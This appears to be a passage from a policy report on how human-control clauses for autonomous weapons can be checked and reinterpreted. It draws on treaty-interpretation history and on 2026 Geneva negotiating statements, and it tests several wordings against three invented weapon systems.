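| A minimum time and minimum information | No | If it sees detailed logs | If it can obtain the logs | Yes, but not whether the officer paid attention |
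| "Appropriate" or "meaningful" judgement | No | Rarely | It can rule on the evidence it gets | Partly, from tests and interviews |

A rival can prove a breach more easily than it can confirm compliance. If it captures a munition with two warheads, it can show that the army broke a one-warhead limit, but it can't tell from a captured munition with one warhead whether the thousands still in storage comply. An AI supplier that can't see how the military uses its model has much the same problem, even with a contract.

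Courts are unusual because they can decide what a vague word means as well as what happened. If a rule requires "appropriate" judgement, a court is therefore more useful than an ally with better access to the facts. But a government may withhold the logs as secret, and many attacks never come before a court that has jurisdiction.

The ranking shows only how easily each requirement can be checked, and an easily checked requirement can be nearly worthless. Anyone with access to a control room can confirm that someone is sitting in it, whether or not that person decides anything. Requiring a minimum time and minimum information is probably the best compromise for an internal inspector, because both are measurable and a hurried operator can't meet the requirement. Rivals negotiating a treaty would have to rely more on physical limits or agree to something like the glass box.

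### Norms that nobody can verify

Some governments and campaigners would accept a clause that outsiders can't check, and there is some precedent for relying on one. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays, and blinding lasers, although none of these bans has compliance measures. Armies teach such bans to recruits, and soldiers can refuse to take part in a breach or report it. For autonomous weapons, Gubrud and Altmann would begin with a simple declaration that states will forgo them, and add detailed limits later.

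Formal verification may make less difference than it appears to. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its parties demand "challenge inspections", but nobody has ever carried one out. But it also describes the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification, as notoriously violated. So a ban without inspectors can fail badly, at least if a government thinks the weapon is worth having.

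*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists conditions that make arms control more likely to work: the line between banned and permitted weapons is clear, the weapon seems more horrible than useful, states can somehow check on each other, and only a few states need to agree. A promise that a human will decide on any nuclear launch meets these conditions fairly well, even without inspections, because few states have nuclear weapons and they lose little by making this promise. A promise of meaningful control over drones that hunt trucks meets them poorly, because many armies want such drones and it is hard to tell a real decision from a nominal one, even from inside the control room.

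Private groups have sometimes done the checking that a treaty left out. Gubrud and Altmann say the campaigners' monitor for landmines and cluster munitions has in practice served as an independent verification mechanism. But mines leave craters, fragments and injured people who can describe what happened, while a bomb's crater doesn't show whether an officer spent an hour or 20 seconds on the decision. Evidence that approval was only nominal has to come from people who were present when the decision was made. Most of what the public knows about the checks on Lavender's targets came from officers who talked to a journalist, and at least one of them seems to have believed that approving a bombing should involve more than he was doing.

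## How agreed words are reinterpreted

An army whose officers spend 20 seconds on each target can meet a duty to use "appropriate" judgement without slowing down, if its lawyers decide that 20 seconds is appropriate. The clause's wording stays the same, and outsiders may never learn that its official meaning has changed. Governments have reinterpreted arms treaties, war-powers laws and surveillance laws in this way. Some of those attempts failed, for reasons that are useful to anyone drafting a human-control clause.

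### Five routes to a looser text

Suppose a defence department's lawyers have always taken "appropriate levels of human judgment" to mean that a commander must study recent images of a road before each launch of a truck-hunting drone. The lawyers could relax this duty most simply by issuing a new opinion that one look each morning covers the whole day. Just Security points out that the phrase has no formal definition, and American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague, so the new opinion would not contradict Directive 3000.09.

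The department could also change a definition elsewhere and leave the paragraph that requires senior review as it is. If new guidance treated "every truck on this road today" as a "specific target group", the drone would count as semi-autonomous and would no longer need that review.

Replacing a policy changes the meaning of every text that refers to it, unless the text refers to a fixed version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, requires every agency with a national security role to align its own policies with the memorandum and review them every year.

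The same order provides for a classified annex. The annex may have nothing to do with autonomous weapons, but officials can use a secret document to define a public word while people who can't read the document still dispute what the word means. According to Just Security, the natural reading of the directive is that the United States doesn't currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons. It adds that the department has never directly said it isn't deploying them.

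A government can also put its own reading on record when it adopts a text. A delegation that failed to remove a word can still join the consensus and say what it takes the word to mean.

### How to read a treaty

The main rules for interpreting treaties are in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which the United States never ratified but largely accepts as customary law. Article 26 requires parties to perform their treaties in good faith. Article 27 bars them from using their internal law to excuse a failure to perform, so the Pentagon couldn't defend a treaty breach by showing that it had followed its own directive.

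Under Article 31, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. According to *Article 31 General rule of interpretation* (2017), the context includes the preamble, the annexes and any related agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The interpreter must also consider any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning, and any later practice that "establishes the agreement of the parties" about it. A word has a special meaning only if the parties intended one.

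Article 32 of the Vienna Convention lets an interpreter use preparatory work, such as drafts and negotiating records, to confirm a meaning already reached under Article 31 (full text in Villiger, *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, 2009). The interpreter may use this material to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads to an absurd or unreasonable result. The law firm Aceris Law describes this as a hierarchy that protects the treaty's plain language.

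A future treaty might require "control and human judgment", and a government might claim that a two-hour timer provides the control. The ordinary meaning of "control" allows this reading, since a thermostat controls a boiler. If the treaty's next sentence makes humans responsible for the control, that context weakens the claim. Both sides could cite the drafting history, because the United States and Greece accepted the phrase for opposite reasons. But if every party relied on timers for ten years and nobody protested, their practice might establish agreement that timers were enough.

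Without a court, each government applies these rules to itself, often leniently. The other parties still have a text they helped write and shared rules for arguing that a government is misreading it.

A ministry that interprets its own directive answers to no other party. It doesn't need to show that its new reading was the original intention, and it can amend the words if a reading becomes embarrassing. Outsiders can rarely sue over a reading, and the June memorandum expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Even when a dispute over a published federal regulation reaches a judge, the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Kisor v. Wilkie* lets courts defer to an agency's reasonable reading of its own rule if the rule is genuinely ambiguous, as a rule that uses the word "appropriate" may well be.

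### What Türkiye and Russia said in September 2026

A few hours before the Geneva expert group adopted its report on 4 September, Türkiye stated the understandings on which it would join the consensus. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that the references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing international humanitarian law, and that nobody should read them as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also did not accept that the text reflected customary law.

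Few delegations had asked for constant control, so that part of the statement gained Türkiye little. The claim about existing law matters more because, like the American position earlier that week, it lets a government justify an attack that nobody controlled.

Türkiye also interpreted a sub-paragraph on changes to a weapon's mission, which Human Rights Watch (2026) had welcomed as an assurance that only a human could change the target and mission parameters. Türkiye said the sub-paragraph didn't preclude autonomous functions within parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. Under this reading, if an officer authorises attacks on any truck in a province for a week, the drone can choose new roads and new trucks all week without leaving its parameters. The sub-paragraph may have been removed overnight. The following week, France listed limits on a system's changes to its own mission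 parameters among the elements missing from the adopted report.

At that later meeting, held to prepare for the November conference, Russia called human control an important means of ensuring compliance with IHL but said that its "specific forms and methods" should be left to states, according to another United Nations transcript. Türkiye offered a reading that other governments could dispute, but Russia went further and wanted each government to decide for itself what counts as control. A government with that choice is unlikely to conclude that its own weapons lack human control.

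Other participants had a stricter view. The ICRC (2026) had called the draft's control paragraph a requirement and its measures practical guidance on meeting it. Austria warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Panama accepted that the adopted elements weren't binding, but said states couldn't interpret them in ways incompatible with their existing obligations, such as accountability for violations.

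None of these statements changes anyone's legal obligations. The report isn't a treaty, so the Vienna Convention doesn't apply to it. For the same reason, Türkiye's statement isn't a reservation, which excludes or modifies the legal effect of a treaty provision. For now, the statement's value is political. If someone accuses Türkiye of breaking a commitment, it can use the statement to show what it agreed to.

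The statements could matter more if negotiators copy the wording into a treaty. "Control" is ambiguous enough for an interpreter to turn to the preparatory work, which would probably include the Turkish statement, but that statement shows only what one state thought. No delegation objected when the Chair asked for further comments, though silence from people waiting to finish a text is weak evidence that they agreed. The Chair's own understandings on paragraph 25 should be stronger evidence, since he presented them as the basis on which the whole group had proceeded. Russia's statement came after adoption, so it is even weaker evidence of what the group meant.

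The rest of the public record is thin on the final changes, where detail would be most useful. According to 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report by China's Xinhua news agency on The Washington Post's findings, negotiators made those changes in a closed session, with the UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. If two governments later disagree about why a phrase was removed, they may have only their own notes to rely on.

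The November conference left a clearer record of how one word changed. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument had become an agreement to "elaborate" one by 3:30 on the last morning. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. A supporter of binding rules could say that elaborating an instrument includes negotiating a protocol, and in ordinary English it may. Russia would reply that it had refused the word "negotiate", and this time outsiders would know about the refusal.

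### "Currently" in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited their defences against long-range missiles. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms. Article II defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.

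By 1985 the Reagan administration was working on lasers and other new devices that might destroy missiles from space. In October it announced that the treaty allowed it to develop and test them. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the definition covered only the three listed components, so Article V didn't apply to lasers. An accompanying text, Agreed Statement D, restricted only the deployment of systems "based on other physical principles". Sofaer argued that the negotiators wouldn't have needed Statement D if Article V already covered such systems.

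On the older, "narrow" reading, the word "currently" showed that the list described 1972 technology and that anything doing the same job was also an ABM system. Statement D still had a purpose, because the treaty permitted some fixed, land-based defences and the negotiators needed to say what would happen if somebody built those with lasers.

Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, rejected the broad reading, as did the Soviet government. Within days Secretary of State George Shultz promised that the missile-defence programme would keep to the narrow reading for the time being, although he called the broad one fully justified. Senator Sam Nunn then studied both the Senate's 1972 debates and the secret negotiating record, and reported in March 1987 that neither supported Sofaer. A Senate speech by James Buckley, one of only two senators to vote against the treaty, was particularly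 awkward for the administration because he had complained that the treaty would prohibit the development and testing of space-based lasers.

No court decided the matter, but Congress limited spending to tests that fitted the narrow reading. When the Senate approved a new treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1988, it attached a condition that the United States would interpret that treaty as the president and the Senate had both understood it at the time of approval. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty in 1993. Nine years later the United States withdrew from the treaty, which the text allowed on six months' notice. Blocking a reinterpretation doesn't always keep a government bound by a limit, because the government may still be able to withdraw from the treaty.

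### "Hostilities" over Libya

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, towards the end of the Vietnam War. Under the law, a president who sends forces into "hostilities" without a declaration of war must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must then end the operation after 60 days unless Congress authorises it, with up to 30 more days if the troops need them to withdraw safely.

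American forces began attacking targets in Libya on 19 March 2011, and President Obama reported to Congress two days later. The 60 days ran out on 20 May. By then NATO had taken command, but American aircraft, including armed drones, were still carrying out strikes. On 15 June the administration told Congress that these operations weren't the kind of "hostilities" the time limit covered. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, gave senators four reasons on 28 June: the mission was limited, American troops faced little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and the military means were modest.

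Koh had some support for this. Congress had left "hostilities" undefined, and in 1975 government lawyers had told it that the word meant units actively exchanging fire with an enemy. But the House committee's report on the original bill said the drafters had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because the new word was "somewhat broader in scope". Under Koh's reading, a country could bomb another for months without engaging in hostilities, as long as nobody could shoot back.

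The New York Times reported that the Pentagon's general counsel and the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had disagreed with this interpretation, and that the president sided with Koh and the White House counsel. In June the House of Representatives voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation, but on the same day it rejected a bill to cut off much of the funding. A federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by ten members of Congress, ruling that they had no standing to sue. Neither Congress nor the courts had overturned the interpretation when the operation ended in October.

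The Washington Post reported in November 2025 that the Justice Department had made a similar argument to Congress about strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. It said the strikes weren't hostilities because drones carried out most of them and the boats' crews couldn't endanger Americans. This argument fits autonomous weapons even better than piloted drones, since an autonomous weapon can keep its owner's troops even further from danger.

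### "Relevant" in the Patriot Act

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to order businesses to hand over records. From 2006 the FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation". Most people would take this to mean records about a suspect, or perhaps the suspect's contacts.

That May the secret court began ordering telephone companies to hand over details of nearly all their customers' calls, including the numbers and times but not the conversations. In reasoning published in August 2013, the government argued that the entire collection was relevant, even though few of the records mattered, because analysts needed all of it to find those few. In 2012 they had searched it using fewer than 300 telephone numbers and other identifiers.

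Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall knew of the reading and opposed it, but secrecy rules prevented them from explaining it. In 2011 Wyden could only warn that Americans would be stunned to learn how their government had secretly interpreted the law. The secret court repeatedly approved the programme, hearing only from the government, and fourteen of its judges had signed orders by 2013.

In June 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of the orders, addressed to a Verizon company. The American Civil Liberties Union sued. As a Verizon customer, it could show that the government had collected its records. On 7 May 2015 the federal appeals court in New York ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that section 215 didn't authorise the programme. The judges thought the government had made the words "authorized investigation" meaningless by tying the records to counterterrorism in general.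 They also rejected the argument that Congress had endorsed the government's reading by renewing the law, since the public and many members of Congress hadn't known about that reading.

The court didn't order an immediate halt, because section 215 was about to expire. Congress passed the USA Freedom Act on 2 June. The act ended the bulk programme that November by requiring each request to name a "specific selection term", such as a person or an account. It also required the government to review the secret court's significant opinions and publish as much of them as possible.

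### What protected the words

| | ABM Treaty | War Powers Resolution | Section 215 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second body with authority | Senate, through funding and its consent to treaties | Congress, which was divided; a court declined to rule | A secret court, and later an appeals court |
| Drafting record | Public Senate debates contradicted the new reading | A public House report contradicted it | Public, but the new reading was secret for seven years |
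| Concrete words | "Space-based", although "currently" was open | "60 days", but not "hostilities" | Few until 2015 |
| Stated purpose | To limit missile defences | To give Congress a share in decisions about war | To investigate terrorism and spying |
| Result | The old reading won | The new reading survived | The new reading lasted nine years |

Review by a second body made the largest difference, but only when that body was willing to act and heard both sides. The secret court had full authority over section 215, but it approved a reading that the first ordinary appeals court to examine it rejected. For Libya, the House could have cut off funding and chose not to. Directive 3000.09 has no comparable outside interpreter unless Congress takes on the role. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) covers Senator Kelly's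 provision in the defence bill. If that provision became law, the Pentagon would still interpret it first, as the administration did with "hostilities", but Congress would be able to defend wording it had enacted itself.

The drafting record helped Nunn because he also had a vote on the budget. Critics of the Libya reading had good evidence too, but it achieved very little. Concrete words were harder to reinterpret. The White House did not dispute the length of the 60-day limit, so its lawyers turned to "hostilities", the vaguest word in the sentence. A clause with a precise time limit on "autonomous attacks" would be open to the same treatment, and "attack" is the word most likely to be reinterpreted.

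Whether a stated purpose prevents a rule from being reinterpreted depends on the purpose. The ABM Treaty was meant to limit missile defences, which was a reason not to read it as exempting lasers. But when the purpose was to catch terrorists, almost any record seemed worth collecting. A human-control clause whose only stated purpose is compliance with IHL helps a government argue for less human control if it says its machines comply better than its soldiers do.

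Japan's constitution shows that a text can have all four protections and still lose much of its original meaning. Article 9 renounces war and provides that Japan will never maintain "land, sea, and air forces, as well as other war potential". Its nouns are concrete, and it states its purpose as international peace. In the public debates of 1946, Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida told parliament that the article renounced even wars of self-defence. The Supreme Court can strike down unconstitutional laws. Yet Japan has had armed forces since 1954, on the official view that the article permits the minimum needed for self-defence. In 2014 the cabinet decided that these forces could also help to defend an ally under certain conditions.

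The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether these forces are constitutional. Successive governments wanted them, the United States encouraged them, and most voters came to accept them. Their defenders could also cite the ban's stated purpose. A late amendment had put the words "In order to accomplish the aim of the preceding paragraph" before the ban on forces, and some lawyers concluded that forces for any other aim were allowed. Still, it took 60 years to extend the forces' role from self-defence to defending an ally, and the wording probably accounts for part of the delay.

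### When the meaning ought to change

Some of these changes may have been improvements. Many Japanese would say that a sensible reading kept their constitution from imposing a rule that no country in a dangerous region could follow. Open-ended words have to apply to things their drafters never saw, and a clause that nobody may reinterpret can become useless or harmful. If a treaty required a person to watch the video from every drone, and ten years later software noticed civilians far more reliably than people did, insisting on the original meaning of "watch" might cost lives.

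International courts accept that the meaning of a treaty's words can change over time. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica the right to navigate Nicaragua's San Juan river for "comercio" (commerce). Nicaragua argued that in 1858 the word meant trade in goods. In 2009 the International Court of Justice held that the word now covered carrying tourists, because the parties had used a general term in a treaty of unlimited duration and must have expected its meaning to evolve.

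In the ABM dispute, the narrow reading extended a 1972 ban to lasers that nobody had yet built, while Sofaer's reading froze the definition at 1972 and so exempted everything invented later. This is an exception to the usual picture, in which strict readers want old meanings and permissive readers want new ones. If a human-control clause listed the sensors and software of 2026, a manufacturer could make Sofaer's argument about its next model.

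For a clause on autonomous weapons, then, the procedure for changing its meaning matters more than whether it changes. In the river case, a court decided after hearing both governments, and Article 31 lets treaty parties adopt a new reading together. A department that reinterprets "appropriate" in a classified opinion consults nobody outside the government. Congress already requires a briefing when the department changes Directive 3000.09. It could also require one when the department's lawyers reinterpret the directive and, following the USA Freedom Act, require them to publish as much of the opinion as secrecy allows.

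## Three weapons tested against each wording

Reinterpreting a clause matters mainly when the clause neither clearly allows nor clearly forbids a government's weapon. This section applies seven wordings to the same three systems to show roughly how common such cases are. The systems and their numbers are invented, but armed forces already use very similar ones.

### The gun, the munitions and the list

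A radar-guided gun on a crewed warship is in automatic mode and fires at anything flying towards the ship at low altitude and faster than 200 metres a second. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second appears on the radar 8 kilometres away. The gun opens fire when the missile is 2 kilometres away, so the supervising sailor has 20 seconds to stop the gun from firing.

On land, a commander studies hour-old images of 100 square kilometres of farmland and then sends twenty loitering munitions to search it for two hours. Each has one warhead and no radio link, and dives into the first vehicle that matches the profile of a six-wheeled truck. The enemy moves troops in these trucks, but some local farms own them too. If each munition has a 2% chance of hitting a farm truck, the twenty will hit an average of 0.4 farm trucks. The chance of hitting at least one is 33%, assuming the errors are independent.

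Software at a headquarters lists 180 people a day as targets. An officer spends 20 seconds approving each name, or an hour in total, and the crews of ordinary aircraft then bomb the people on the list. If one name in ten is wrong, as officers reportedly said of Lavender, each day's list includes 18 people who aren't militants.

The test treats every wording as binding, although the Geneva texts are not binding and no state has adopted the Red Cross proposals. It uses Amodei's description of Anthropic's restriction as the free-standing ban. It applies "meaningful human control" to individual attacks, as the original proposal did. For the two suppliers' clauses, it assumes that the supplier's model picks the targets, even where that would be impractical.

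| Wording | Ship's gun | Twenty munitions | Target list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-standing ban on fully autonomous weapons | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| OpenAI's clause | Allowed | Depends | Depends |
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed | Depends | Allowed |
| "Meaningful human control" | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | Allowed | Depends | Allowed |
| Geneva text, September 2026 | Allowed | Depends | Allowed |
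| Red Cross proposals | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

"Allowed" means only that the wording doesn't forbid the use, which may still be unlawful under IHL. "Depends" means two competent lawyers could reach opposite answers in good faith.

Only two of the 21 answers are "forbidden". Almost every wording allows the gun, though for different reasons. Both Geneva texts cover it, because a gun that can destroy a missile can also kill a pilot, but their restrictions are easy to meet over open sea. The directive exempts it from senior review. The Red Cross proposals allow it because it shoots at missiles, which the ICRC lists first among its examples of military objectives by nature.

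Most of the wordings allow the target list because they regulate autonomous weapons, and this is software whose output a person approves.

### Who would settle the doubtful cases

| Doubtful case | Whose interpretation counts | Fact that would do most to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause, munitions | The Pentagon's, unless a court hears a dispute | Whether any law or policy in force requires human control of such a launch |
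| OpenAI's clause, list | The same | Whether any law or policy requires a person to approve each strike |
| Directive 3000.09, munitions | The senior reviewing officials', or the deputy secretary's if there is a waiver | Whether they have approved this munition for farmland with civilian traffic |
| "Meaningful human control", gun | The government that owns the ship | How often supervisors stop the gun in drills when the target is a friendly aircraft |
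| "Meaningful human control", munitions | The government that launches them | Whether the commander could rule out farm trucks for the full two hours |
| "Meaningful human control", list | The government whose officer approves the names | What the officer knew about each person before the 20 seconds began |
| December draft, munitions | The government that launches them | How many farm trucks normally use those roads at that time of day |
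| September text, munitions | The same | What the commander knew about the traffic, and how that shaped the launch |

In all eight cases, the party that wants to use the weapon answers first, and its answer is often final. It also holds most of the evidence. An outsider could count farm trucks on satellite images but would need the army's help to learn what a commander or officer knew.

"Meaningful human control" is the only wording that leaves it unclear whether each of the three systems would be forbidden. The South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 (2026) reports that Pakistan, in the 2025 Geneva talks, distinguished between judgement about whether an attack is lawful and control, meaning the ability to act on that judgement.

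By that test, the officer with the list has plenty of control because they can refuse any name, but 20 seconds leaves little room for judgement. The commander of the munitions may have judged the farmland carefully but can't stop or redirect them after launch. The sailor can stop the gun and has only one simple thing to judge, which is probably why the gun is the easiest of the three to defend. The phrase doesn't specify how much control makes up for a lack of judgement, or vice versa.

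### The same answer from two Geneva texts

Neither Geneva text makes clear whether the munitions are allowed, but an objector would have a harder case under the later one. The December draft bans uses whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit. An objector could argue that nobody could have anticipated which trucks the munitions would find across 100 square kilometres in two hours, especially since farmers drive the same kind of truck.

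The adopted report omits other provisions besides the earlier language on predictability. According to Hankyoreh 21, the version published on 14 September no longer contains this ban, the cap on engagements or the rule against a weapon changing its own mission parameters without a human. Human Rights Watch adds that references to design and development were also removed. The objector would have to show that the launch broke IHL in some other way, or that the commander failed to exercise the control and judgement the text still requires.

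The effect of deleting the ban depends on whether the ban went beyond existing law. Israel told the group on 2 September that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm using the information available before an attack. It said that lawful use does not require anticipating the weapon's own effects, and it wanted to keep only the duty to limit them. The United States objected that the ban duplicated another provision that already required lawful use.

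These objections are hard to reconcile. If the ban only repeated existing law, deleting it shouldn't make any unlawful launch lawful. If Israel was right, the December draft would have forbidden some launches that IHL permits, and the September text now allows them. Austria agreed with the United States that the ban reflected existing law, but considered that a reason to keep it, and pointed out that no delegation had questioned it before.

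### Changing one fact at a time

| Change | Answers that change |
|---|---|
| The munitions get a radio link, and two operators can call off strikes | Free-standing ban: forbidden to allowed |
| The munitions also can't strike until an operator approves | Free-standing ban and Red Cross proposals: forbidden to allowed. Directive and both Geneva texts: depends to allowed |
| The munitions' target profile becomes persons | None |
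| The officer takes 40 seconds for each name | None |
| No officer approves the list, and armed drones attack the people on it | Free-standing ban and Red Cross proposals: allowed to forbidden. "Meaningful human control": depends to forbidden. Directive and both Geneva texts: allowed to depends |

The radio link takes the weapon outside the free-standing ban, which, as Amodei describes it, covers only weapons that take humans out of the loop "entirely". But the two operators have ten video feeds each. If they divide their attention equally, each feed gets six seconds a minute, and a munition may dive while nobody is watching it. The other wordings forbid the weapon unless the operators must approve each strike, but most of them don't require an approval to take longer than a second.

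The link that enables a person to intervene also removes a technical barrier to using OpenAI's cloud-only model as the weapon's controller, so preventing that use depends more on the contract's wording.

Changing the target from trucks to people increases the danger but doesn't change what the wordings forbid. Hankyoreh 21 gives the example of software trained to recognise soldiers with rifles that has instead learned to look for a person holding something long and thin. It might attack a civilian with an umbrella or on crutches. The munitions also have no link through which anyone could notice a surrender. An army would find the launch much harder to defend under "meaningful human control" or either Geneva text, but it could still argue that only enemy soldiers were in the area and none was likely to surrender.

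The result under the Red Cross proposals stays the same only because they already forbade targeting the trucks. If the munitions had targeted tanks, the proposals would have allowed them, but would have forbidden them if the target profile were then changed to persons. No other wording in the test forbids a weapon it would otherwise allow just because the target is a person. The directive comes closest, since the ship's gun would lose its exemption and need senior approval if it also selected people in small boats.

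Doubling the approval time from 20 to 40 seconds turns the officer's one hour of work into two, but none of the seven wordings sets a minimum time that 40 seconds would meet and 20 would not. A clause requiring at least 30 seconds would have changed the result. Under "meaningful human control", the extra time would help if the officer used it to open the file, but using it to confirm again that the person is male would not help find the 18 mistakes.

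Removing the officer changes six of the seven answers. The software and the drones now form an autonomous weapon, so the clauses that had not covered the list now do. OpenAI's clause still depends on whether some other text requires human control. Under most of the wordings, then, whether an officer approves at all matters far more legally than whether the approval takes a second or an hour. An army that wants to keep its list outside the clauses has a strong reason to keep an officer involved, but hardly any reason to give that officer more time.

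### The least restricted system may do the most harm

If the officer misses every mistake, the list exposes 18 non-militants a day to bombing. One launch of the munitions hits 0.4 farm trucks on average, or two people if each truck carries five. Yet five of the seven wordings allow the list, and none clearly allows the munitions. The figures for harm are invented, and a more accurate list or a busier road would bring them closer together.

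The Red Cross proposals illustrate the problem best. One of them would ban lethal autonomous weapons whose target profile "represents one or more persons". Every entry on the list represents a person, but the ban would not cover the list, because an officer approves each entry before a crewed aircraft drops the bomb. The December draft from the GGE on LAWS had a similar gap. It advised states to take measures against automation bias, which would apply to the training of the sailor who supervises the gun, but not to the officer with the list, who is much more likely to need it.

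OpenAI's clause could cover a target list that the directive and the Red Cross proposals don't restrict, because its second half isn't limited to weapons. That half forbids using the model to "assume other high-stakes decisions" that require human approval, and bombing a person is plainly a high-stakes decision. The Decoder also lists automated high-risk decisions among the company's three red lines.

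This wording might still achieve little. It would apply only if some law or policy required a person's approval, and the Pentagon could answer that the officer gave it. OpenAI would have to argue that an officer who approves 180 names in an hour has let the model "assume" the decision. That is a reasonable reading of the word, but the company would probably need the console logs to prove its case, and those belong to the Pentagon.

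### Where a lawyer could dispute the table

A lawyer for the army could challenge the conclusion that the free-standing ban forbids the munitions by comparing them with the gun. If one sailor watching a screen keeps a human in the loop, the lawyer could argue, so does a commander who chose the farmland, the hours and the kind of truck. The best reply is that the sailor can still prevent the next shot, while the commander can do nothing once the munitions have left. It therefore seems better to read the ban as forbidding the munitions, though the army has a real argument based on the word "entirely".

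The same lawyer could argue that the Red Cross proposals allow the munitions, because a truck built to carry troops is a military objective by nature and the farms merely bought old ones. The ICRC's examples of such objectives are missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, followed by "etc.", so they don't exclude an army truck. But its reasoning counts against this type of truck, because farmers also drive them to market, and one may well be civilian when the weapon strikes.

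An opponent of the target list could dispute its "allowed" mark under the September text. Suppose the software has a setting that sends names straight to armed drones, and the army says it never uses that setting. In the United Nations transcript, the Chair understands the test to be what a system can do, so the software and the drones might already be an autonomous weapon, even while the officer still approves names.

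The army would reply that the two systems have never operated together. An engineer could check in an afternoon whether the setting exists. But whether an unused connection makes two separate systems one weapon depends on what "operating together" means, and the governments that adopted those words haven't agreed on their meaning.
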